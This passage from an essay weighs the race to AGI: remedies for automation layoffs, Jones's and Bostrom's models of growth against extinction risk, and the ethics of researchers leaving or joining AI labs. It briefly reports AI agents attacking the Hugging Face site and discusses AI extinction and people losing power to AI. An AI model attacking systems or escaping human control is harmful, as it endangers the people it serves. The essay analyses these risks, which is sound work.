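| New generations | −0.08% |
| Overall | +0.20% |

The overall gain is small, about 0.2%. Beraja and Zorzi (2022) had put it at 4% in the working paper, so the size of the benefit depends on how the model is built. Their evidence also comes from wages since 1980, which is a reasonable guide to a technology that leaves people other occupations to move into, but a poor guide to AGI.

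This problem gives employers no reason to regret automating, because the losses fall on workers who can't wait for their income to recover, not on rival firms. It supports a case for government action, but not the claim that employers are acting against their own interests.

### Which remedies change the decision to automate

A policy can compensate people for automation without changing how much employers automate. In the layoff-trap model, an employer automates less only if the policy changes what the employer gains from automating one more task. The table shows several policies applied to the seven firms.

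| Policy | Share of tasks automated |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Basic income | 65% |
| Tax on profits | 65% |
| Retraining that doubles the income people recover, from 30% to 60% | 67% |
| Giving workers all the profits | 61% |
| Severance pay of 32 cents per automated task | 35% |
| Subsidy of 30 cents for each task a person does | 35% |
| Tax of 30 cents per automated task | 35% |

A basic income gives everyone money to spend whether or not a firm automates, so it raises sales without changing the firm's choice. It could make the problem slightly worse by attracting new competitors. A tax on profits doesn't change the choice either, because whatever earns a firm the most before a 20% tax also earns it the most afterward.

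Retraining slightly increases automation, because firms lose fewer sales when displaced workers earn more. But it also makes automation less harmful, so the level that would be best for the seven firms together rises from 35% to 50%. The gap between that level and the one the firms choose narrows from 30 percentage points to 17.

Giving workers shares in their employer lets them spend some of the saved wages, but most of that money goes to other firms. An employer gets back only about 7 cents in sales for each dollar of profit it gives its workers, so few would share profits voluntarily.

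The original abstract of *The AI Layoff Trap* says that "only" a tax on automation can correct the problem. The revised abstract, which Ganz quoted in August 2026, rightly omits that word. Mandatory severance pay raises the cost of automating each task, as a tax does, and the money goes directly to the displaced worker. Falk and Tsoukalas reject bargaining as a solution because severance would lower both the level of automation firms choose and the level that suits them, leaving a gap between the two. That gap hurts the firms' profits, but it is a weak objection if the aim is to slow automation or protect workers.

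Workers would need bargaining power to win such payments. The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* argues that policy decisions that weakened workers' bargaining power explain slow wage growth much better than technology does. Restoring that power would help workers whether or not AI causes a shortage of demand.

Employment subsidies also work, but they cost the government money. In the seven-firm example, the government would pay 30 cents for every task that people still did (65% of tasks), whereas the tax would raise 30 cents for every task that firms automated (35%). Fornaro and Wolf like subsidies for a different reason. They assume a subsidy too small to change which tasks firms automate, but it still makes workers cheaper to employ, which holds down inflation and supports workers' income. When the economy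 is already at full employment, however, the subsidy can crowd out investment.

If firms are in Banerjee and Wang's stag hunt, a temporary policy might be enough to bring back the teams that were replaced. Banerjee and Wang propose that automated firms pay firms that keep their teams, much as California makes carmakers that sell too few electric cars buy credits from those that sell more. The payments would end once all the teams were back, and the government would spend nothing. But rebuilding a team means recruiting and training people, and Banerjee and Wang find that it is better to let automation continue if too few teams are left.

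### Objections to taxing automation

A tax on automation needs a definition that an inspector can apply. If a lawyer drafts a contract with AI in half the time, it is unclear whether the firm has automated half a task or given the lawyer a better tool. A tax on AI use would fall on both. Falk and Tsoukalas suggest combining payroll and purchasing records with compulsory reporting. This might identify a call centre that replaced its staff, but it would reveal much less about a company that stopped hiring graduates.

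Firms could also move the automated work abroad. Falk and Tsoukalas suggest international coordination or a charge on imports, similar to the carbon charges some governments impose. Either would take years to negotiate, and a country that fears losing the race to AGI may not want to tax its own companies' use of AI.

A government could also choose a tax when a subsidy is right, or the reverse. In the seven-firm example, the right policy is a tax of 30 cents a task if displaced workers recover 30% of their income, but a subsidy of about 9 cents if they move to jobs that pay 20% more. Nobody knows which outcome will be closer to what happens over the next ten years of AI. Bivens sees little evidence, even in optimistic forecasts of what AI will do, that it calls for specially designed policies.

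Many economists would rather let firms automate and share the proceeds. Atolia, Holland and Kreamer, in *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation*, ask which policy workers would choose for themselves. In their model, workers who can vote for a partial basic income pay for it by taxing capital more heavily than labour in the long run. This wouldn't close the gap in the layoff-trap model, but that gap may be small if a central bank can keep spending up.

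The best answer to this comes from Beraja and Zorzi, who argue that compensation on the necessary scale is expensive. Wage supplements that helped displaced workers as much as Beraja and Zorzi's tax would cost about $20,000 for the average worker in an automated occupation. The total would far exceed what the United States budgets for its programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade. A government that won't spend that much could still slow automation, though other workers and later generations would bear part of the cost.

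## Whether the race is good for everyone taken together

Even if the race to AGI leaves some people worse off, it could be good for people as a whole. In July 2026, more than 200 researchers and executives said in a joint statement that AI could bring "major gains in living standards" but also "large-scale job displacement" (Hemmadi, 2026, *Prominent economists and tech leaders say AI's impact must be studied*). If both happen, whether the race is good overall depends on how one weighs the gains against the losses.

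### Four tests on one island

Suppose an island has 90 workers, who each earn $40,000 a year, and 10 owners of land and machinery, who each receive $240,000. AI doubles the island's output from $6 million to $12 million and halves wages. Each worker then earns $20,000 and each owner receives $1.02 million.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Everyone gains | Fails, because each worker loses $20,000 |
| The winners could compensate the losers | Passes, because the owners gain $7.8 million in total and the workers lose $1.8 million |
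| The winners do compensate the losers | Fails, unless each owner hands over at least $180,000 |
| Total welfare rises | Depends on what an extra dollar is worth to rich and poor people |

If an extra dollar does everyone the same amount of good, welfare doubles along with output. More realistically, doubling someone's income does them about as much good whether they start rich or poor. Each owner's income has roughly quadrupled, which is two doublings, while each worker's has halved. Because there are nine workers for every owner, total welfare falls. With the same total income for each group, total welfare would rise only if owners made up at least about a third of the islanders.

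So far, "collectively rational" has meant that no other joint choice would leave everyone better off. On the island, keeping AI out fails this standard, because AI with compensation would be better for everyone. AI without compensation meets it even though nine people in ten lose half their income, because every alternative would leave the owners worse off.

Whether compensation is practical depends partly on where the winners' gains come from. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017) distinguishes the surplus that innovators earn from the income that moves between people when wages and other prices change. An islander whose land becomes more valuable because of AI didn't invent anything, so taxing that gain shouldn't discourage invention.

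Nobody can compensate the dead, however, so if the race might end in extinction, the tests have to apply to people's prospects before the outcome is known. That means asking how much risk the benefits are worth.

### Growth, medicine and the cost of waiting

Defenders of rapid development expect AGI to improve health as well as make goods cheaper. In *The future of AI is already written*, the founders of Mechanize, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), predict cures that could greatly extend billions of lives, and perhaps an end to chronic pain. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that going without superintelligence is also dangerous. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering an operation that might kill them, but who will certainly die without treatment.

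About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence could prevent nearly all of those deaths, nearly that many people would die for each year it was delayed. Slow clinical trials wouldn't change this figure much, because even if treatments took ten years to reach people, delaying AGI by a year would still delay the treatments by a year. But 62 million is an upper limit, since medicine might never be able to prevent some deaths.

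The economic gains are much harder to estimate. Forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade run from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). The low figure would make the economy about 1% larger after ten years, and the high one about 14 times as large. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the high forecasts assume AGI, while the low ones consider only models such as GPT-4, which came out in 2023. The low forecasts are therefore a poor guide to what winning the race would bring.

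O'Neill and colleagues also object to using growth as the measure. They argue that more income does little for people whose needs are already met, and that explosive growth could be catastrophic for the environment. The first point has a large effect on how much risk growth can justify.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The economist Charles Jones supposes, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), that AI makes consumption grow at a rate g but has a chance δ (delta) of killing everyone in each year that it runs. Society should keep running it until

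v(c) = g/δ

where c is consumption per person and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth around $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000 a person, so v is about 6. Another year of AI costs δ × v in expected loss of life and brings g in extra consumption, so it is worthwhile as long as δ × v is smaller than g.

Jones generously assumes that AI raises growth to 10% a year. If people value a year of life at six years' consumption (v = 6), starting the AI is worthwhile only if the annual risk is below 10%/6, or about 1.7%. If the risk is 1%, g/δ is 10, and society should run the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years' consumption.

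How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists describe this with a number, γ (gamma), which also measures aversion to risk. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption does the same amount of good, as in the islanders' case, and v rises with the logarithm of consumption. Consumption then has to grow 55-fold to raise v from 6 to 10, which takes 40 years and carries a total extinction risk of 33%. If γ is 2, v equals 7c − 1, with today's consumption counted as 1, so v reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher. Society should then stop after four and a half years, having taken a 4% risk.

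The two risks Jones tries, 1% and 2% a year, are made up, and the result is very sensitive to them. At 2%, society shouldn't start at all, even if γ is 1.

The acceptable risk also depends on how much a person consumes. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American should accept an annual risk of up to 4%, while someone who consumes twice as much should accept less than 0.8%. People who run AI companies are rich, so on this model they have less reason than most to risk their lives for growth, though they may hope for other benefits, such as a longer life.

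Jones's second model includes that hope. In this model, AI carries a one-time risk of extinction when society adopts it, but it may also halve the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth taking.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and longer lives |
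|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2, even unlimited consumption justifies at most a 7% risk. Welfare has a ceiling in this case, and the average American is already six sevenths of the way to it.

The benefit of longer lives isn't capped in the same way. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year, on top of the chance of dying, which falls from 1% a year to 0.5% with AI. A life is therefore worth 1/(1% + 1%), or 50 years, without AI and 1/(1% + 0.5%), or 67 years, with it. A 75% chance of 67 years is worth the same as 50 years for certain, so longer lives alone would justify a 25% risk. This accounts for most of the 29% in the table.

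### How much future people count

If society gives future people more weight, it has more to lose from extinction. With γ at 2, Jones finds that lowering the discount rate from 1% to −0.45% reduces the extinction risk worth accepting in exchange for unlimited consumption from 7.1% to 3.1%. As the weight on the future keeps rising, the acceptable risk falls to zero.

But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change in the discount rate raises the acceptable risk to 91%, because every later generation would also live longer. This figure depends on holding the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. In a simpler version, with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, doubling the human lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%.

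These figures are no reason to hurry, because Jones's calculation compares adopting AI now with never adopting it. Future generations could have the same long lives if society built a safer AGI 50 years later, and they would lose very little from the delay. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay while the risk is still falling. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* extends his model to include progress on safety during a pause, and in its corrected code, pausing is sometimes the best choice. Bostrom showed in 2003 that a very long delay can be worthwhile for the sake of future people if it reduces the risk of extinction.

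Waiting is costly mainly for people who are alive now, and they are the only people Bostrom counts in his 2026 paper.

### When to build superintelligence

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. A launch with a probability x of killing everyone increases life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%.

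This threshold depends heavily on how many years superintelligence would add to people's lives and how much they value later years. If it added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%. If people cared 3% less about each successive year, which is Bostrom's medium discount rate, the threshold would fall to 44% even with lives of 1,400 years. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, so he also tries models in which each extra year is worth less than the one before. In those models, it is best to wait somewhat longer.

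Comparing "now" with "never" leaves out the most useful option, waiting until the risk is lower. Suppose a launch today has a 50% chance of killing everyone, each year of safety research cuts the remaining risk by a tenth, and 2.5% of people die each year from other causes. The best time to launch is after nine years, when the risk is 19%. A fifth of the people alive at the start will have died by then, but waiting still raises a typical person's chance of reaching a successful launch from 50% to 64%. If the risk started at 15%, waiting would not be worth it.

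But people would disagree about when to launch. In the same example, someone with a 10% annual chance of dying would want to launch immediately, while someone with a 0.5% chance would want to wait more than 20 years. Bostrom concludes that old, sick and poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that giving priority to the worst off therefore favours speed. He considers and rejects an argument for delay, which holds that a life is more or less complete at 70, so the old have little to gain from superintelligence while the young could lose a great deal.

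Most people care about more than their own lifespan. An old woman might refuse a gamble that improved her own chances if it also put her grandchildren at risk. Bostrom replies that young people care about their grandparents too, so these concerns may roughly cancel out. But this reply doesn't address the concern of someone who wants humanity to continue after everyone now alive has died. A critic of the LessWrong version called the calculation nearly irrelevant to policy. Bostrom answered that he was only working out what its moral standpoint implies, not defending that standpoint as the correct one. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as an argument for acceleration and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

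For many of the cases he models, Bostrom recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing before deploying it, often for months or a few years. He expects safety research to advance fastest in the first weeks and months after AGI exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. He offers little evidence for this assumption, but if he is right, a race creates a serious problem, because a developer with a rival close behind may not dare to pause when pausing would do the most good.

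Suppose that when AGI arrives, launching it carries a 30% risk of death, and that pausing for a year before launch would halve the risk. A typical person would have an 83% chance of surviving both the year and the launch with the pause, compared with 70% without it. Racing would have to bring AGI forward by nearly seven years to make up the difference. An argument for building AGI soon therefore doesn't by itself justify racing to build it.

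Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early and discredit later attempts, or exempt the military and push AI research into secret programmes. Chips could keep improving during the pause, making progress dangerously sudden once it ended. These are good reasons to be careful about how and when to pause.

### Steering AI towards workers

Developers choose what kind of AI to build as well as when to build it, though the discussion so far has covered only the timing. The kind that is most profitable for them isn't necessarily best for everyone. A firm that buys AI considers its own costs, not the effect on wages elsewhere or, in the layoff trap, on other firms' sales.

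Suppose the islanders could have chosen a different AI, which raised output to only $10 million but raised wages to $44,000. If they could move money from owners to workers without loss, they should choose the AI that doubles output and share the proceeds. But if half of every dollar transferred were lost, for example through tax avoidance or lower investment, raising each worker's income to $44,000 would leave the owners with $5.88 million. The owners would have $6.04 million with the alternative AI, so that AI would be better for them and no worse for the workers.

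Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) reach the same conclusion more generally in *Steering Technological Progress*. Steering technology towards workers is worth more when the social safety net is less efficient. In their framework, an innovation is better for workers if it makes their labour more useful, if the workers it affects have low incomes, and if labour earns a large share of the income from the goods it helps produce.

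As technology reduces the value of labour, steering becomes more valuable at first, then less valuable past a certain point. If even the best AI for workers would only raise a doctor's pay from $2 an hour to $3, she would be better off with a share of the machines' output. Korinek and Stiglitz find that policy should then rely more on redistribution, and that any remaining steering should aim at human well-being rather than at making workers more productive. Steering is therefore mainly a policy for the years before AGI.

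### Acemoglu's case and the replies to it

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, is the best-known advocate of steering. In MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, he says of AI, "We're using it too much for automation and not enough for providing expertise and ..." His essay *Will AI Replace Workers?* (2026, translated by the Chinese site Huxiu) gives the example of a tool that predicts what a pupil will struggle with, so that the teacher can help in time. Like Brynjolfsson, Acemoglu thinks it is wasteful to make AI imitate people, because the two are good at different things. People reason well from a few examples and learn from one another, while AI finds patterns in enormous amounts of data.

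He blames the industry's preference for automation on several things. Large technology companies make their money from advertising and from selling software to businesses, and their dominance of the market makes it hard for firms with other ideas to enter. Their leaders are also fixated on AGI and underestimate what people can do. His remedies include taxing labour and capital at the same rate, taxing digital advertising, funding demonstration projects with public money, and creating a market in which experts can sell high-quality data.

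Acemoglu expects AI to be able to fully take over less than 5% of work in the next ten years. If AGI arrives in that time, this forecast will be far too low, and people will have less left to complement. His case for steering is strongest if he is right that AI will remain different from human intelligence, with different weaknesses.

In *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI* (2026), the economist Karthik Tadepalli rejects the idea of "pro-worker" technology because a technology's effect on workers depends on the economy. For example, cheaper products can raise the demand for labour. This is a fair warning against subsidising AI just because it is labelled pro-worker, but it doesn't make it impossible to steer technology in workers' favour. Korinek and Stiglitz's criteria for steering already include features of the economy, such as who produces a good and how much they earn, though a government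 would need to predict a technology's effects on them.

*The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) collects a series of questions about AI that Acemoglu posted on Twitter in October 2026, along with Joshua Gans's reply to each. Acemoglu began by asking whether the danger is superintelligence or "distorted intelligence", meaning AI that pursues badly specified goals and becomes more likely to malfunction as people demand more of it. He suspects that distorted intelligence is why AI agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Gans describes Acemoglu's solution as confining AI to safe uses and treating it more like a laboratory pathogen than an everyday tool.

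Gans replies that an AI can be both superintelligent and distorted, and that safety researchers have long feared this. He agrees that the people who train AI impose their own preferences on it and on everyone who uses it. But he opposes restrictions on its use, because they would stop most people from experimenting and leave discovery to a few. He says such restrictions would have prevented most current uses, and probably his own start-up. He would rather fix harms as they appear, and is optimistic because people have learned to live with one another's distortions.

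The disagreement depends largely on whether people can undo the harm. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* summarises a study in which Gans argues that some harms, such as whether AI replaces workers, are hard to assess without deploying the AI. Slowing down therefore makes little sense if people can withdraw the AI or repair the damage later, but the argument is weaker if they can't. A company can rehire customer service staff if its chatbot fails, but nobody can reverse an extinction, and people who had gradually lost their influence over governments might not get it back. Gans's approach therefore suits many uses of today's AI much better than the launch of a superintelligence.

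Acemoglu's second question was who should decide the direction of AI. He argues that if AI will transform every part of life, democratic institutions should make that decision and not leave it to experts. He lists the opposing arguments, including that most citizens don't understand AI well enough and that competition between companies, and between the United States and China, keeps development on a good path. He finds much of this unconvincing. The claim about competition is particularly doubtful, since rivals may neglect safety even when all of them would prefer not to.

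### Whether useful technology gets built anyway

The founders of Mechanize think choosing between AI that assists workers and AI that replaces them is a "false choice". A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, but a factory could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. They conclude that full automation is inevitable and that people can only decide whether to hasten it.

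Barnett and colleagues support this with cases of simultaneous invention. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Aztec and Spanish societies both developed irrigation, street grids and the concept of zero after more than 10,000 years apart. These examples show that stopping one inventor rarely stops an invention, but they are weaker evidence of what happens when governments restrict everyone.

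Attempts to restrict a technology have often failed. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printing but could not contain Protestantism. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. American controls on strong encryption in the 1990s collapsed within five years.

Other technologies have been easier to hold back. The United States nearly ended the growth of nuclear power, which Barnett and colleagues attribute to substitutes such as coal and gas. They accept that human cloning is a real counterexample, but note that it would take decades to give anyone an advantage and has been feasible for only about a generation. They think nuclear weapons are a better comparison for AI, because nothing else could do the same job and many countries built them. Yet only nine countries have them today, and many more could have built them,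 so states sometimes forgo an advantage even when it seems overwhelming.

Societies can also change which technology wins without banning anything. The Cosmos Institute, in a rebuttal of the Mechanize essay, cites renewable energy as an example and calls for an equivalent in AI. There is also some evidence against firms' common claim that they must automate to stay competitive. In *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, Gans relates that firms make different choices in countries where workers have more power, and still seem to compete globally. He finds this a compelling case against inevitability. Kulveit adds that humanity's ability to coordinate could improve, so past failures don't settle what people can do in future.

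Barnett and colleagues may still be right about the very long run. If AGI is possible and enormously useful, a permanent worldwide ban would be hard to maintain. But they concede that people can delay and regulate a technology, and in Bostrom's calculations a delay of a few months or years can greatly affect who survives. They also say that the benefits of full automation will probably far exceed the costs, but they don't estimate the costs. Even if somebody will eventually build AGI, building it sooner isn't necessarily better.

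## What follows for the individuals who take part

A researcher who thinks the race to AGI is a mistake still has to decide whether to work on it. An investor has to decide whether to buy shares in an AI company, and an accountant might have to decide whether to accept well-paid work teaching an AI system accountancy. Each of them can ask whether their choice would change anything, whether they share responsibility for what everyone does together, and whether taking part serves their own interests. The answers may differ, as they would for a researcher who is easy to replace, partly to blame and well paid.

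### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

For a researcher with a job offer, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If I turn the job down, somebody else will take it.
2. They will do it about as quickly as I would, and no more safely.
3. So the world will be no better if I turn it down.
4. Taking the job is wrong only if it makes the world worse.
5. So it isn't wrong for me to take it.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this argument in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He gives the example of a scientist who admits that his country would do better not to research chemical weapons, but says, correctly, that somebody else will do the work if he refuses. Hired killers and death-camp guards could make the same argument, but few people would accept it from them. Glover nevertheless thinks the argument is hard to refute, especially for anyone who judges actions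 by their consequences.

He rejects the popular reply, "What if everyone did that?" Described accurately, the scientist is "taking a weapons job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take". If everyone in that position did the same, the result would be no worse than if they all refused. A cruder version of the test, which ignores how other people will behave, can lead to terrible decisions. For example, a country might disarm because the world would be better if every country did, and then be destroyed because no other country had.

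Glover prefers to check whether the two outcomes are the same. A scientist who refuses the job might instead do useful research that the person who takes it might never have done. Refusing might also influence colleagues, and it lets the scientist campaign against the weapons without looking like a hypocrite. These effects often count against taking the job, but a scientist with no influence, a large family and no other offers might do better to accept.

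### How much one departure could change

A researcher might instead say that one person among thousands makes too little difference to matter. Glover answers with a story about 100 bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch, a plate of 100 beans. They feel guilty, so when they return a week later, each takes a single bean from every plate. No bandit has noticeably harmed anyone, but the villagers still have no lunch. Glover concludes that when harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a fraction of it, even if that fraction is too small to notice.

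A small share of an enormous harm can also be large. Suppose one researcher's departure lowers the chance that AI kills all eight billion people by one in ten million. That would save 800 lives on average. The one-in-ten-million figure is invented, and if the researcher's replacement cared less about safety, the departure might instead cause 800 deaths on average.

A purely selfish researcher should stay, even at a company that they think may kill them. If leaving cut their risk of death by one in ten million, that would be worth $1 to someone with 40 years left, valuing a year of life at $250,000 as in Jones's calculation. Leaving could easily cost them hundreds of thousands of dollars in pay and shares.

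The philosopher Derek Parfit worked on cases like this from early in his career (Dancy, *Derek Parfit*, 2020). As with the two bakeries, each person does what is best for themselves and everyone ends up worse off.

Being replaceable can also be a reason to leave. *Five mistakes in moral mathematics* (Parfit, 1984) describes a case in which four people can together rescue 100 trapped miners. You could be one of the four, or you could save ten other people elsewhere while a fifth volunteer takes your place. The miners will live either way, so joining the rescue would save ten fewer people, even though your equal share of the credit would be 25 lives. Similarly, a safety researcher whom an equally good colleague would replace should look for useful work that nobody else would do. They can justify staying by the good they do only if they believe they are better than their replacement.

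### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who stayed

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of research into training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he thought their safety work was inadequate for the pressure the companies were under, but he did not call it fake.

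Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares in it would have vested. He kept his shares in OpenAI. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but he expected that the pressure to race would lead to cut corners. He also thought people in the industry were sometimes too afraid of OpenAI or China, and used that fear to justify pushing ahead. If he is right, the claim that someone else will build advanced AI anyway is less certain than it sounds inside an AI company.

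Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct about the danger. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

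Coxon and Hubinger seem to disagree very little about the risk, but Coxon worked on making models more capable, while Hubinger works on making them safe. If less worried people of equal skill replaced both of them, Anthropic's models would become capable about as quickly as before, but its safety research might get worse. Coxon could therefore have been right to leave and Hubinger right to stay. However, safety research can also help a company race by making its products easier to sell and improving its reputation.

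Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the following day. Glover conceded that a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could matter a great deal, but Coxon wasn't famous. Mrinank Sharma writes in *Why I Left Anthropic* that he didn't expect the attention his resignation letter received in February 2026. Researchers may underestimate how many people will listen when they leave. But such resignations are no longer rare, so later ones may attract less attention, and attention doesn't necessarily slow AI development.

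### The argument that careful people should be at the frontier

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he estimates a double-digit percentage chance that advanced AI destroys humanity's future and says that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He doesn't think medical or economic benefits justify building superintelligence with current knowledge. He thinks the only viable justification is that somebody else may build it anyway.

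He argues for going because AI companies can do some good things that outsiders can't easily do, such as studying the most advanced models, showing the public and officials how those models misbehave, and setting an example for the industry. He thinks the world is probably better with Anthropic in it, but adds that a fair comparison must include what its staff would otherwise be doing. He also argues that one person's work can do more good than harm even at a harmful company. But he warns that people should judge this case by case and adjust for their own biases, since by default an employee strengthens whatever the company is doing.

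Carlsmith also takes the objections seriously. Safety researchers are already concentrated at Anthropic, where they may come to think alike. Employees may speak less freely, and their presence may persuade the public to trust the company too much. Their shares also give them a financial reason to want it to grow. In the comments, an Anthropic employee who holds shares says that they hardly affect his decisions, and another reader replies that people don't notice everything that influences them. As a precaution, Carlsmith manages his finances so that he could comfortably leave.

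The case for staying is weakest when safety becomes expensive. Carlsmith is wary of relying on Anthropic to do the right thing if that would cripple its business, and he says it may at some point be right for the company to drop out of the race. A careful employee is most valuable if they can affect that decision. Someone who has no say in it, and whose technical work a colleague could do equally well, has a much weaker reason to stay.

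### Sharing responsibility for what a group does

Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. He would have died even if one of them had not fired, but it would be strange to say that neither did anything wrong. In 1984 Parfit thought that we sometimes have to judge such acts by what the group does together, but in *What We Together Do* (1988) he argued that we never need to. We can still blame each gunman for what he was trying to do, and for the risk that only his bullet would hit.

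Katz argues that a person can contribute to a wrong without making a difference to it, as when one customer among millions buys from an abusive company. This argument doesn't settle how much such a small contribution should matter. A researcher who designs part of a dangerous system contributes much more than a customer who pays for a subscription, even if both are replaceable.

Some people would refuse to take part whatever the consequences. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian writer's view that lies may rule the world, but not through him. Glover objects that other people may suffer so that one person can avoid being involved. If Hubinger left and a careless person took his job, Hubinger would avoid taking part in a catastrophe but make it more likely. Glover also separates judging an act from judging a character, so one can admire Coxon's sacrifice and still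 think he could have done more good by staying.

### The investor's choice

Someone who buys existing shares in an AI company pays the previous owner, not the company. Refusing to buy may lower the share price slightly, but other buyers will usually make up most of the difference. An investor who puts new money into a young company can have more effect, especially if few others would offer the same terms. Such an investor can also set conditions, though these should be in writing. Carlsmith reports some evidence that early investors in Anthropic believed it was committed to not advancing the frontier of AI. Anthropic has since advanced that frontier.

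AI shares can be a kind of insurance for workers. Suppose a person who earns $60,000 a year owns $20,000 of them. If AGI halves their pay and the shares rise to six times their value, the gain of $100,000 covers more than three years of lost wages. The insurance is worthless if everybody dies, or if the law stops protecting small shareholders. And if millions of workers buy AI shares, AI companies can more cheaply raise the money to replace those workers.

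### Experts who train their replacements

In October 2025, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to help train its AI to build financial models, a core part of junior bankers' work. Catalini and colleagues warned about this kind of job, but an expert can have good reasons to take it.

Suppose an AI company needs 500 experts to automate much of the work in an occupation of 100,000 people. Each expert earns $30,000 for 200 hours of work, and the automation then lowers everyone's pay in the occupation by $10,000 a year. An expert who refuses gives up the $30,000 and still loses the $10,000 a year, because someone else will take the job. Accepting is therefore a dominant strategy. But the experts earn a total of $15 million, while the occupation loses $1 billion a year. After three years, even the experts who took the money are worse off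 than if everyone had refused.

Former bankers have less to lose, since the harm falls mainly on people who still do the job or hope to start. Customers may benefit from cheaper work, so what is best for the occupation isn't necessarily best for everyone. A boycott would be hard to organise, because retired experts and experts abroad could supply the same data. Many workers have no choice, because their employer already has their documents, code and recorded calls.

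### Stopping work together

AI companies may be able to replace any one person who leaves, but not a large group who leave together. Suppose the companies need 1,000 people with some rare skill, and 1,200 people have it. If one leaves, a company can hire one of the 200 others. If 600 leave, at least 400 jobs stay empty.

Suppose that 600 researchers stopping for three months would lower everyone's risk of death by one percentage point. At the value of life used above, this would be worth $100,000 to each of them. If each lost $75,000 in pay, even selfish researchers would be better off stopping together, although any one of them would be foolish to stop alone. *Could frontier AI researchers collectively slow the race*, a May 2026 proposal on LessWrong, would have researchers pledge to pause work on AI capabilities if enough of their peers at all the leading companies did the same, so nobody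 would have to stop alone. But each researcher would do better still by continuing to work while 600 others stopped, so some might not sign.

Employees have so far taken more modest joint action. In February 2026, Google and OpenAI staff published a letter opposing government pressure to relax limits on military AI. They wrote that playing the companies against each other "only works if none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Making employees' positions known helps if the companies are in a stag hunt. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies later signed a July letter calling for tools to slow AI development, a much smaller commitment than stopping work.

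### The Hollywood writers' contract

Unions can make joint action binding. The Writers Guild of America won limits on AI in its 2023 contract with the major Hollywood studios, after a strike of nearly five months. Under the contract, which ran until May 2026, text produced by AI did not count as literary material, so a studio couldn't use an AI draft to reduce a writer's credit. Studios couldn't require writers to use AI, and had to tell writers if any material given to them was produced by AI. The contract also set minimum numbers of writers for many television series, which limited replacement more directly.

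A writer who alone refused worse terms could have lost the job to another writer. The contract covered both the guild's writers and the major studios, so a studio couldn't get around it by hiring a more compliant member, and didn't have to fear that another major studio would ignore it. Pettit's *The Prisoner's Dilemma and Social Theory* asks whether people in such a dilemma should welcome enforced cooperation. The writers had good reason to, because the rule that limited each of them also stopped the others from undercutting them. American competition law also generally exempts union bargaining, while an agreement among the studios alone might have been illegal.

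But the contract didn't ban studios from using AI, and it left open whether they could train AI on writers' scripts. It also couldn't stop audiences from switching to programmes made by companies outside the agreement.

The writers could win these terms because the studios still needed them. AI researchers may not have that advantage for long. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. If later versions can do the work of experienced researchers, a company could use them to fill those 400 empty jobs.

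## What political philosophy says about replacing people

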